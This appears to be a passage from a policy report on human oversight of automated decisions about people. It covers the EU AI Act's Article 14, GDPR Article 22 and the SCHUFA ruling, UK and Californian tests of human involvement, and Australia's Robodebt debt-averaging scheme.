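A provider could also split a pipeline into many small programs and call each of them preparatory. In the bank's pipeline, one program fills in missing values, and whether it enters zero or the fruit picker's yearly average for a missing payslip may decide her case. The Commission would treat the programs as a single AI system if their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision, and it applies the same rule to AI agents that carry out linked actions. A component keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't feed results into the decision.

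The draft's most demanding description of a reviewer's work concerns the exemption for software that compares finished decisions with earlier ones. If such software flags a decision as unusual, someone may revise the decision only after "proper" review. The Commission takes this to mean a meaningful and comprehensive review of the software's result and everything the original decision-maker considered. The software must also supply information about the discrepancy it found. Oddly, this standard applies to systems exempt from the high-risk rules, while Article 14 has no comparable standard for reviewing a single output of a high-risk system.

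Laux and Ruschemeier object that providers assess their own systems under Article 6(3), and no authority reviews the assessment before launch. They also point out that a system which only "supports" a decision may still sway the person making it, through automation bias, and that providers of exempt systems have no duty to guard against this. They would allow an exemption only after the provider has checked the system against Article 14(4)(b). The later draft guidelines partly address these objections by excluding tools that make specific recommendations from the exemption, but providers still judge whether their own systems qualify.

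The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor. It had apparently not published one by early December.

### Scientific research

These rules largely do not apply to science. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems, and their output, if the systems were specifically developed and put into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and ...". Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

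Article 14 doesn't require that people be able to oversee software a university builds solely for research, such as a pipeline that takes raw survey data, chooses a statistical model, runs it and drafts the article. If the university later sells the same software to banks for scoring customers, research is no longer its sole purpose, and the high-risk rules apply. Article 2(6) doesn't exclude a general AI agent that scientists use alongside accountants and advertisers, because it wasn't built only for science. But Article 14 usually wouldn't apply when scientists use the agent to analyse data for a journal article, because that isn't normally a listed high-risk use.

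Good reasons for the exclusion include the freedom of science and the fact that nobody is refused a loan because of a flawed analysis in a journal. But the Act does not specify what human-centred AI requires of an automated scientific analysis.

### Rules that don't apply yet

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The duties for systems in the eight areas were due to start on 2 August 2026, but less than four weeks earlier the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the Commission, systems already on the market by the relevant date need to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A bank that keeps an old model unchanged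 could therefore remain outside Article 14 for years.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards weren't ready. Once the EU has published a harmonised standard's reference in the Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for such standards in May 2023. They missed the first deadline in April 2025 and the extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated by its research service). By October 2026 there was one harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026, which concerns quality management.

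The standard on human oversight is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published it in August as part 3 of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the public could comment until 7 October. The draft divides oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. DIN's contents list also shows a clause for cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. If these provisions stay in the final standard, a provider could probably comply by offering a system that acts first and lets people correct it afterwards, at least where the correction can wait.

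Much therefore depends on who writes the standard. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in how these standards are developed. Openness matters for the public's agency because engineers and company representatives on a standards committee may end up deciding what "effective" oversight means, with few voters aware of it.

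### Is it enough to be aware of automation bias?

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14(4)(b) is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They criticise it for requiring too little. A provider could add a line to the manual warning that people tend to trust machines too much, and consider the duty fulfilled. That would make the overseer aware of the bias but might not make them any less prone to it.

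The division of duties makes this worse. Psychologists attribute automation bias to many causes, including tiredness, workload, task complexity, screen design and whether anyone holds the person accountable for the result. The provider controls the screen and the manual, but the bank controls most of the rest, since it decides how many files an officer gets in a day and whether she has to justify overruling the model. Yet the Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers have a matching duty under Article 26, because an overseer who doesn't know about the bias hardly has the "necessary competence". Their reading is plausible, but a bank's lawyers could dispute it.

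Enforcement would be hard as well. One wrong decision doesn't prove automation bias, because the officer may have agreed with the model for good reasons. An expert would need to examine many decisions, perhaps with time stamps showing how long the officer spent on each, and would need to know what the right decisions were. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example in which a provider treats its recruitment software as fair if women's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of men's. Ten women and ten men apply, and the software picks three women and four men. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which fails the provider's test, though one more woman would have made the numbers equal. An overseer who lets the result stand may be deferring to the machine, or she may have concluded that seven people are too few to show anything.

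The wording can be partly defended. Awareness is one of five abilities, and the whole article is subject to the requirement that oversight be effective, so a warning in a manual shouldn't be enough by itself. Laux and Ruschemeier read it this way too. Legislators also had reason not to demand that providers eliminate automation bias, because researchers don't fully know how to. Pushing overseers to distrust the system can also cause mistakes, since an officer who has learned to doubt every output might refuse a seasonal worker whom the model had rightly accepted. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the law's one-sided focus could reflect a choice to tolerate human error as long as it doesn't shift power to machines. If so, this is where Article 14 comes closest to protecting autonomy for its own sake, and the people harmed by that choice include applicants whom officers wrongly refuse.

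They propose that the harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on human-AI interaction. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with what is known about all the relevant biases. The draft oversight standard goes some way towards this by including a clause on testing for automation bias as well as one on awareness of it.

### How would anyone test oversight?

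Whether oversight is effective is an empirical question, and regulators have not agreed on how to answer it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two opposite approaches. In one, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that the overseer is adequately trained and knows about automation bias, and that there is a stop button. A checklist is cheap and any auditor can use it, but an organisation can pass every check even if its overseers miss most of the errors.

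The alternative is an experiment in which overseers work with the system for a set time and researchers record whether they spot bad outputs and override them correctly. Suppose the bank gives an officer 200 of the model's decisions, 20 of which are wrong. She catches 15 of the wrong ones but also overturns 9 of the 180 correct ones. The bank needs both figures, because an officer who overturned every decision would catch all 20 errors but also reverse all 180 correct decisions. Nobody can say whether the first officer passes, because neither the Act nor any finished standard sets a threshold.

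Such experiments are expensive and need people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction. The results may not carry over to another bank, or to the same bank after the model is updated or the staff change. Testing is harder in credit because the bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. It can plant obvious mistakes, such as an income with a missing zero, but it can't easily find out how often the officer lets through mistaken refusals that are harder to spot. For fairness, there may be no single right answer to test against, because definitions of fairness conflict.

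Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if an organisation justifies it only afterwards. Small companies, on the other hand, may avoid useful systems because they can't tell what the law demands. Courts could settle what counts as compliance case by case, as they have with "reasonable care", but only once there is an established practice to compare with. Little such practice exists so far for AI oversight. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with checklists and adding experiments where the checklists give no clear result.

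Spain's guide is an early attempt at usable guidance. AESIA wrote it with participants in a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies try out systems under an authority's supervision, and intends to update it as the European standards develop. The guide goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph, proposes measures for each, and ends with a self-assessment questionnaire. It uses two invented systems as examples, one that grants public aid automatically and an insulin pump for people with a chronic disease. In the pump example, a faulty sensor misreads the patient's blood, the software proposes a wrong dose, and the patient takes it without a doctor checking it.

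The questionnaire has the usual weakness of checklists. But AESIA also lists "forced error" among its measures for awareness. The name suggests a simple exercise in which the organisation gives the overseer a wrong output and sees whether she reacts. A hospital could do this with simulated insulin doses, and a bank with invented applicants, using far fewer resources than a full experiment would need. Knowing that some outputs are deliberately false also gives the overseer a reason to keep checking. However, the exercise only covers errors that somebody thought to plant. A bank that has never noticed that its model handles seasonal workers badly wouldn't think to include one among its invented applicants.

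## Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment: when a human signature is not enough

Article 14 of the AI Act lets software make final decisions about people, provided that someone can oversee it. Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, is stricter because it gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions that a machine makes alone, whether or not the software is a high-risk AI system. It is the general rule in EU law that comes closest to banning end-to-end automation. Its scope depends on how much a person has to do before a decision no longer counts as automated.

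### Conditions, exceptions and safeguards

Article 22 applies if three conditions are met: there is a decision about a person, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on that person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The bank's refusal letter to the fruit picker meets all three conditions. A streaming service's choice of films for her would normally fail the third.

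An organisation may still automate such a decision in three cases:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights.
- The person has given explicit consent.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law has to provide suitable safeguards. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

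The contract exception is the most useful to a bank, and also the most disputed. The EU's data protection authorities interpret "necessary" narrowly. Automation isn't necessary if the organisation could reach the same goal by an effective but less intrusive method. An officer could have read the fruit picker's application, so on this view the bank has to explain why one didn't. Consent is also hard to rely on, because it must be freely given, and someone who can only get a loan by consenting to an automated decision has little choice.

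### From France in 1978 to the GDPR

The rule is much older than current AI. France's data protection law of January 1978 began by declaring that information technology must serve every citizen, which is close to what the EU now calls human-centric. Its second article barred courts from basing any judgement of a person's behaviour on an automated profile. Public authorities and private companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision.

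Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive extended the weaker of these two rules to all EU members. It covered decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. When the European Commission explained its draft in 1992, it worried that a human decision-maker may give a computer's result too much weight because it looks objective, and so abdicate responsibility. Three decades later, Article 14 of the AI Act called this automation bias. But because of the word "solely", the directive seemed not to apply once a human decision-maker was present, even one who simply deferred to the computer.

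### A token gesture

The data protection authorities addressed this loophole in guidelines they adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The person who carries it out needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

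The loan officer who sees only "9 per cent" and two buttons would fail this test, because she hasn't considered the relevant data. Her colleague who asked for a year of payslips would pass. So would an officer who reads the finished recommendation and the full file and has the power to disagree. A well-informed approval is therefore enough for meaningful human involvement, even without participation as this report uses the word.

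An officer's involvement has a drawback for the fruit picker, because the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision apply only if the decision was solely automated. If an officer reads her file carefully and refuses her anyway, Article 22 gives her no right to contest the refusal. She may have other remedies, such as the right to correct wrong data, but a bank that lawfully automates the decision may have to give her more opportunity to challenge it than a bank that employs a prejudiced officer.

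### SCHUFA: who decides when a bank follows a score?

SCHUFA is Germany's best-known credit agency. It calculates the probability that a person will meet their payment obligations and sells the resulting score to banks and other companies. A person called OQ in the court documents was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and to delete some that were allegedly wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined in general terms how it calculates scores, but it refused to reveal which data it had used or how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy.

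OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse. After it rejected the complaint, OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22.

SCHUFA argued that it makes no decision, because it sends a score to the bank and the bank chooses whether to lend. The argument has some merit, since SCHUFA doesn't know how much the customer wants to borrow or what else the bank has learned, and two banks can treat the same score differently. On this view, scoring is preparation for a decision, and Article 22 applies only to what the bank does next.

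The Wiesbaden court saw that this would leave a gap. Under the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. If the bank alone makes the decision, SCHUFA doesn't have to provide that information, and the bank can't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. The bank could also say that one of its employees made the decision, in which case Article 22 would apply to neither the bank nor SCHUFA. The court also reported that an insufficient score leads banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost every case.

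In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled against SCHUFA (case C-634/21). It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Profiling, a form of automated processing, produced the score, which significantly affected OQ because of how the bank used it. The Court concluded that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates such a score and a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which protects people even if they never invoke it.

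The judgment still allows credit scores. An agency can rely on one of the exceptions in Article 22, and the Court left it to the judges in Wiesbaden to examine whether a provision of German law on scoring qualified. But neither the bank nor the agency can avoid Article 22 merely by having a bank employee sign the refusal.

SCHUFA can also be stricter than the authorities' guidelines. If an officer reads the whole file, has full authority, and still refuses nearly everyone with a low score, her involvement would probably count as meaningful under the guidelines, since she considered the data and could have decided otherwise. Under SCHUFA, the score might still be the decision, because it determined the outcome. The Court didn't specify how strong the score's influence must be. A refusal rate of 98 per cent among people with low scores could show that officers defer to the score, or that the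 score is usually right and careful officers agree with it.

The ruling is also awkward for credit agencies, because their duties depend on how banks use their scores, which they may not know. The same score can be a decision when one bank follows it and only information when another treats it as one factor among many. SCHUFA can explain a score and correct the data behind it, but it can't grant the loan, so the applicant may need a hearing from both SCHUFA and the bank. The Court's approach still seems better than the alternative, in which she could get an explanation from neither.

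### What an explanation has to contain

A second case clarified what the right to information entitles people to. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's finances inadequate. The customer asked how the agency had reached that result.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice held (case C-203/22) that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court said it could be adequate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. An agency that believes the information contains trade secrets must submit it to the authority or court, which then weighs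 the interests on both sides.

The fruit picker's bank might write to her that the model estimated her risk at 9 per cent because the form recorded no income for January, and that the estimate would have been 5 per cent if the bank had entered her average income over the year. She could use this explanation to contest the refusal without knowing any statistics. It would give her more agency than talking to an officer who can only repeat that the system refused her.

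### Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam

In April 2023, eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to work. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola wanted to know how the companies had used software to make decisions about them. Uber had accused some of them of fraud and deactivated their accounts, which ended their work for the company. Uber argued that a specialised team of employees had examined these cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021.

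The appeal judges found that Uber had not shown that its employees' part in deactivating drivers was much more than symbolic, so the deactivations counted as automated decisions. In the Ola case, they also treated the software's fraud probability scores and earnings profiles for drivers as automated decisions. The companies had to tell the drivers more about how these systems worked, despite their claims of trade secrecy.

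A company that claims human involvement must be able to prove it, and an organisation chart with a review team on it isn't enough. A court may want to know what the reviewers saw, how qualified they were, and whether they heard the driver's side. Uber's legal exposure hasn't ended there. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links automated decisions under Article 22 to a fine of 825 million euros on the company.

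### Newer tests in the UK and California

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. UK law now contains the standard that EU authorities had put into guidelines. A minister can also specify by regulation which kinds of cases do or don't count as having meaningful human involvement, and could use this power to make the test stricter or so weak that it has no effect.

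In its guidance on AI and data protection, which predates the Act, the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says reviewers should actively check the system's recommendation and not apply it routinely. They should weigh and interpret the recommendation, consider all available input data and other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it.

The UK's test of human involvement is demanding, but the UK has relaxed the rules for decisions that fail it. Organisations now need one of the three exceptions, in a stricter form, mainly when a decision uses sensitive data. Otherwise they may automate the decision if they tell people about it and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. In the UK, the bank could therefore usually remove the officer without the justification that EU law requires, as long as it made one available afterwards.

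California's privacy agency adopted rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and businesses that use it for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

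This is the clearest of the tests, and a company could check most of it by looking at training records, screens and job descriptions. It is also narrower than the SCHUFA test. An earlier Californian draft would have covered technology whose output was a "key factor" in a human decision, which is similar to a bank drawing strongly on a score, but the agency dropped that part before adopting the rules. In California, an officer who analyses the file and then follows the model every time probably counts as having made the decision herself.

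If no human was involved in a decision, Californian businesses generally have to notify people in advance, explain the technology on request, and let them opt out. They don't have to offer an opt-out for some hiring tools, or if people can appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

### The proposal to loosen Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a sister package to the law that postponed Article 14. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording. The proposed article no longer begins with a person's right, but with the rule that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" if one of the same three exceptions applies. A decision can be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken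 otherwise than by solely automated means".

The second change matters more for banks and employers. It would end the argument that automation was unnecessary because an officer could have read the file. The Commission presented it as a clarification, and would have left in place the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. It also wanted organisations to choose the least intrusive of equally effective automated methods, but that rule compares automated methods only with each other, so it would not lead a bank to use an officer instead.

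European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil rights organisations, objects in *Beyond Simplification* that the proposal turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. EDRi fears that automated decisions would become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and human intervention a formality. Barczentewicz, a legal scholar who favours reform, disagrees in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), calling the new wording on necessity the Commission's most useful clarification of Article 22.

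A human could make almost any loan decision, so under a very strict reading of "necessary" the contract exception would almost never apply. But the Commission's wording is very lenient, because it leaves the organisation with little to justify beyond its need to make a decision at all.

According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft*, the member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, deleted the change in their compromise text of February 2026 and left Article 22 as it was. A rewritten version returned on 21 May in the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). This draft again starts with the right not to be subject to an automated decision, in line with SCHUFA, and then lists the exceptions and safeguards. Barczentewicz points out that the looser idea of necessity remains only in the preamble, which states that an organisation may automate a decision even if a human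 could also take it. A preamble can influence how courts read a law but is not binding, so judges would have to settle how much that statement changes.

The governments then needed five more months to agree on a negotiating position. In June, a group led by Germany asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an account by the Czech trade association AAVIT. The governments agreed on 21 October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). White's summary of the position, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers personal data, AI training and cookies, and doesn't mention Article 22.

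The present Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling apply until the European Parliament and the Council agree on a final text. According to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026), Parliament has received more than 1,000 amendments to the package. It must adopt its own position before it can negotiate with the Council. Rudl expects that in February 2027.

The package could also affect Article 22 indirectly, by making automated decisions harder to discover. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026), which reports a trade union institute's criticism of the package, notes that Uber drivers used their right to access their data to defend their rights at work. The Council of the EU's May draft would let organisations refuse an access request, or charge for it, if they can demonstrate an abusive intention. One of its examples is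 a request made "with the intention to adversely affect a judicial procedure". A company might try to use that example against drivers who are collecting evidence for a lawsuit.

### Who rejected the other 900 applicants?

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job. Software scores and ranks their applications. A recruiter can open any of them but reads only the top 100, then invites eight people to interviews and hires one. Everyone else receives the same rejection email.

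The software determined who fell on which side of the recruiter's cut-off, as it did with the bank's limit of 6 per cent. The employer might say that the recruiter decided on all the applicants because she chose to stop at 100. But she chose that number because of her workload, without considering anything about the person at rank 101 or rank 640, and would have chosen it whoever had applied.

| Test | Who decided on the 900? | What follows for the employer |
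|---|---|---|
| Article 22 and the authorities' guidelines | The software, since nobody considered their data | It needs one of the three exceptions, and must provide the safeguards |
| SCHUFA | The software, since the ranking determined the result | The same, even if the recruiter signs each rejection |
| Amsterdam rulings | The software, unless the employer can prove that staff did more than a symbolic act | It must be able to document any review it claims |
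| UK Act and guidance | The software, since nobody was meaningfully involved | It may usually automate, but must inform applicants and let them contest the result |
| California | The software, since the recruiter analysed neither the scores nor the files | It must give notice and an opt-out, unless an exception applies |

All five tests lead to the same result, but the employer's position differs. In the EU, the employer would probably rely on the contract exception. The authorities accept in their guidelines that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist. This is harder to argue for 1,000 applications. Reading the 900 unread files at three minutes each would take 45 hours, which is a lot of time for one vacancy but clearly possible. Under the Commission's original proposal, a recruiter's ability to read them would no longer count against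 the employer.

The tests start to give different results if the recruiter does slightly more. Suppose she looks through all 1,000 applicants' scores, opens 30 of the lower files that seem oddly placed, and moves five people up. She has now decided on those 30. She has also seen the scores of the remaining 870, so in California the employer could claim that she reviewed the output, though she analysed no other information about them. Under SCHUFA, looking at the scores makes little difference, because the ranking still determined the result for nearly all of these applicants.

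If she instead opens all 900 files and spends a few seconds on each, the employer's records will show a human decision in every case. The legal tests can require that she has the file, the skill and the authority, but they can't guarantee that she uses them. Whether her review is meaningful depends on how people behave when they review a machine's finished work, which the later studies of recruiters and other reviewers examine.

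The decisions about the top 100 may also count as automated. If the recruiter sees the ranks while she reads and invites the first eight, she may have drawn strongly on the ranking. Hiding the ranks from her would make it easier to show that she judged the applications herself.

Involving people earlier counts for little under any of the tests. A recruiter who spent a week with the future team working out what the job requires, and tested the software on past applications, has participated more than one who skims 900 files. Yet each rejection is still solely automated, because Article 22 concerns human involvement in the individual case. This protects applicants with unusual careers whom nobody considered when writing the criteria. But an employer who wants to improve its rejections may do better to accept that they are automated, give applicants the reasons, and pay a recruiter to reopen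 the files of those who object.

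## Australia's Robodebt scheme: removing people from the checking of benefit records

Australia has no general rule like Article 22 of the GDPR. From 2015 to 2019 its Department of Human Services, which paid social security benefits under the name Centrelink, used a method known as Robodebt to pursue people it believed it had overpaid. The department compared benefit records with tax records, and from 2016 software could calculate a debt and send the demand without an officer seeing the case. Many people who received these demands owed nothing or far less than the department claimed.

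### What officers used to check

Benefit recipients in Australia report their earnings every fortnight, because each payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office normally held only an annual total from each employer. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) describes how the department compared the two. Richard Glenn was then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. The department had matched the records since 2004 and found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, but its officers could investigate only the roughly 20,000 with the highest risk.

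An officer asked the recipient for payslips. If these didn't arrive or were insufficient, the officer used the department's legal powers to get payroll records from the employer, and then entered each fortnight's earnings into a program that calculated the debt. Officers could spread the annual total evenly over the period only after trying "every possible means" of finding the real figures. The department's guidelines warned that averaging could give a wrong result if someone had worked for part of the year or had an uneven income.

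The department stopped asking employers in July 2015, a year before it automated the calculation.

| Step | Until mid-2015 | From July 2015 | From July 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases | The 20,000 riskiest a year | The next 100,000 | All the rest |
| Asking the recipient | An officer demands payslips by legal notice | A letter asks her to phone within 21 days | A letter tells her to go online within 21 days |
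| Asking the employer | An officer requests payroll records if needed | Nobody | Nobody |
| If fortnightly figures are missing | An officer averages, as a last resort | An officer averages | Software averages |

The department expected to carry out about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, nearly forty times as many as before. By Christmas 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, a lawyers' journal. Its 2015 pilot had given it reason to expect that averaging would become routine. Only 40 per cent of recipients in the pilot got in touch after the first letter, and half of those accepted the tax office's figures. If later recipients behaved the same way, the department would rely on averaged data in about four cases out of five.

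### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose a fruit picker earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, when she claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The real rules were more complicated, but assume that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100. She reports her income correctly and owes nothing. Her employer, however, has told the tax office that she worked there all year, so the software spreads her pay over 26 fortnights:

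- Average income: 13 × A$2,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight
- Supposed overpayment: 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$450 for each fortnight on benefits
- Supposed debt: 13 × A$450 = A$5,850

If she didn't respond to the letters, the system also added a 10 per cent recovery fee, which brings the total to A$6,435.

If her employer had given the right dates, the software would have spread the money over only the fortnights she worked and found no debt. But employers often had no reason to report dates so precisely. Glenn gives the example of a student who works for two weeks in each holiday and whose employer reports one continuous period.

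Suppose a second fruit picker, with the same pay and the same dates on file, claims the benefit during the 13 fortnights when she is working and hides her wages. At A$2,000 a fortnight she is entitled to nothing, so she owes 13 × A$500, or A$6,500. The software calculates A$5,850, the same as for the honest claimant, because an annual total doesn't show when either of them earned the money. Averaging can therefore understate a debt as well as invent one. The department told Glenn that it had not modelled how many debts would come out too high or too low.

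### Proving that you don't owe the money

Before 2015, the department usually tried to find out what someone had earned each fortnight before claiming money back. Afterwards, it could claim the money unless the recipient showed that the average it had used for their fortnightly earnings was wrong.

Glenn investigated several complaints, including one from Mr S, a casual security guard who said he had claimed benefits only when he had no work. The letter asked him to "confirm" his income, and he did, because the annual figure was correct. The department then demanded A$3,777.43, but reduced the debt to zero after he asked for a reassessment and gave more detail about his earnings.

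Ms H left a job in November 2010, but according to the tax data she had worked there for the whole financial year. When the department demanded A$5,874.53, she couldn't get payslips because the business had changed owners several times. She asked whether Centrelink could contact the employer and, by her account, was told that this was her responsibility. Her file already showed that Centrelink had confirmed her leaving date with the employer in December 2010, but an officer who reassessed her case in November 2016 missed this. The department did not cancel the debt until January 2017.

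The letters concerned income from as far back as 2010. The tax office required people with simple tax affairs to keep records for only two years, and the department had told recipients on its website that six months was enough. In 2016 parliament abolished an effective six-year limit on recovering such debts through the courts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended restoring the limit.

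Robodebt reduced recipients' agency more than anyone else's, even though it gave them more to do. They could formally take part in the decision by entering their pay for every fortnight, and Glenn was satisfied that the software would then calculate the debt correctly. But many didn't realise they should do this, and they had no power to make employers provide old records. Under the old process, an officer would write to the employer if a recipient didn't respond. The new process raised a debt instead, even if the letter had gone to an address the recipient had left years before.

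Glenn considered it reasonable for the department to ask people to explain a discrepancy. Recipients often know best when they worked, and about 20 per cent of those asked had no debt, a similar share to that under the manual process. But the scheme was unfair to people who couldn't answer. Ms C, who had worked casually for several employers, wrote to the minister that she had lost her job because of the stress. A manual reassessment later cut her debt from A$4,386.09 to A$507.55.

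### The courts, the Royal Commission and compensation

In November 2019 the government conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, a former benefit recipient, accepting that it could not lawfully establish her debt solely by averaging tax data. As BTW Media points out, the court made its orders by consent, so it did not judge the whole scheme after a contested trial. The government stopped relying on averaging alone soon afterwards. In 2020 it settled a class action for A$112 million in compensation, on top of refunds. Justice Bernard Murphy called the scheme a "shameful chapter" when he approved the settlement in 2021.

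The scheme affected 453,000 people, according to *Robodebt*, an account by the Australian Greens, a political party. The account cites the Royal Commission's estimate that the scheme, which was meant to save money, cost the government A$565 million net.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, examined Robodebt under the former judge Catherine Holmes. It heard 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023. Information Age reported that Holmes called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism" that was "neither fair nor legal". She recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. She also recommended that departments tell people in plain language when they automate decisions, give them a clear path to review, and publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. Her recommendations included giving a public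 body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

None of the Commission's 57 recommendations requires a person to make or approve each automated decision. Many concern people outside the automated process, including lawyers, frontline staff, tribunal members and the Ombudsman. However, the lawyer Raymond Sun, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, says the key message is that "there should have been a human in the loop".

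The Commission's evidence helped reopen the class action. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. A year later parliament passed a law to facilitate the payments (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The law exempts compensation for about 125,000 people from tax and income testing, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Without the exemption, the compensation could have reduced recipients' current benefits.

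### Laws on automated government decisions

In 2023 the government accepted 56 of the recommendations, fully or in principle. But on automation it promised only to consider a legal framework and an auditing body (iTnews, *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*). In July 2026 it was still planning the framework, in work led by the attorney-general (Carolino, 2026, *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care*).

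A narrower change to the Privacy Act, adopted in 2024, is due to take effect on 10 December 2026. Organisations, including federal agencies, will have to state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they automate using personal information. Such a disclosure could have alerted a careful reader to Robodebt, but it wouldn't have included how the department calculated the fruit picker's figure of A$5,850.

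Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, proposed much stricter rules in September 2026. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), her bill would require risk assessments, meaningful explanations, a public register of systems and audits by the Ombudsman. It would also generally bar agencies from automating decisions that call for discretion, and people would have to be able to override high-risk systems. OPAX listed the bill as before parliament that month, but few bills from members outside the government become law in Australia.

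An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) argues that nothing has changed since the Royal Commission. Its main example is a newer automated assessment for vulnerable people, in which a reviewer can only order another assessment by the same system. If the system's rule is wrong, running it again on the same facts gives the same wrong answer. Terry Carney, a law professor, is less dismissive of the reforms, arguing in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that they protect individual rights better than before but do little about the structural causes of such failures.

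### Did automation cause the harm?

Robodebt supports the view that people supply context that data lack. An officer who talked to a recipient could learn that "Maccas" in her benefit record was the McDonald's in her tax record, or that her job had ended in November. In the interim process of 2015, everyone who responded still spoke to an officer. The online system of 2016 left recipients to supply that context themselves, through a form that many didn't understand.

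In its *AIAL OCI Speech and Paper*, the Ombudsman's office lists the department's approach to finding facts, and the quality of information it was prepared to act on, as the first difference between the new system and the old. That change came before the software. For a year, officers averaged incomes by hand whenever recipients didn't respond, and that rule gives A$5,850 for the fruit picker whether an officer or a computer applies it. The officers' involvement might not have counted as meaningful under the European tests, because they lacked the relevant data and no longer asked employers for it.

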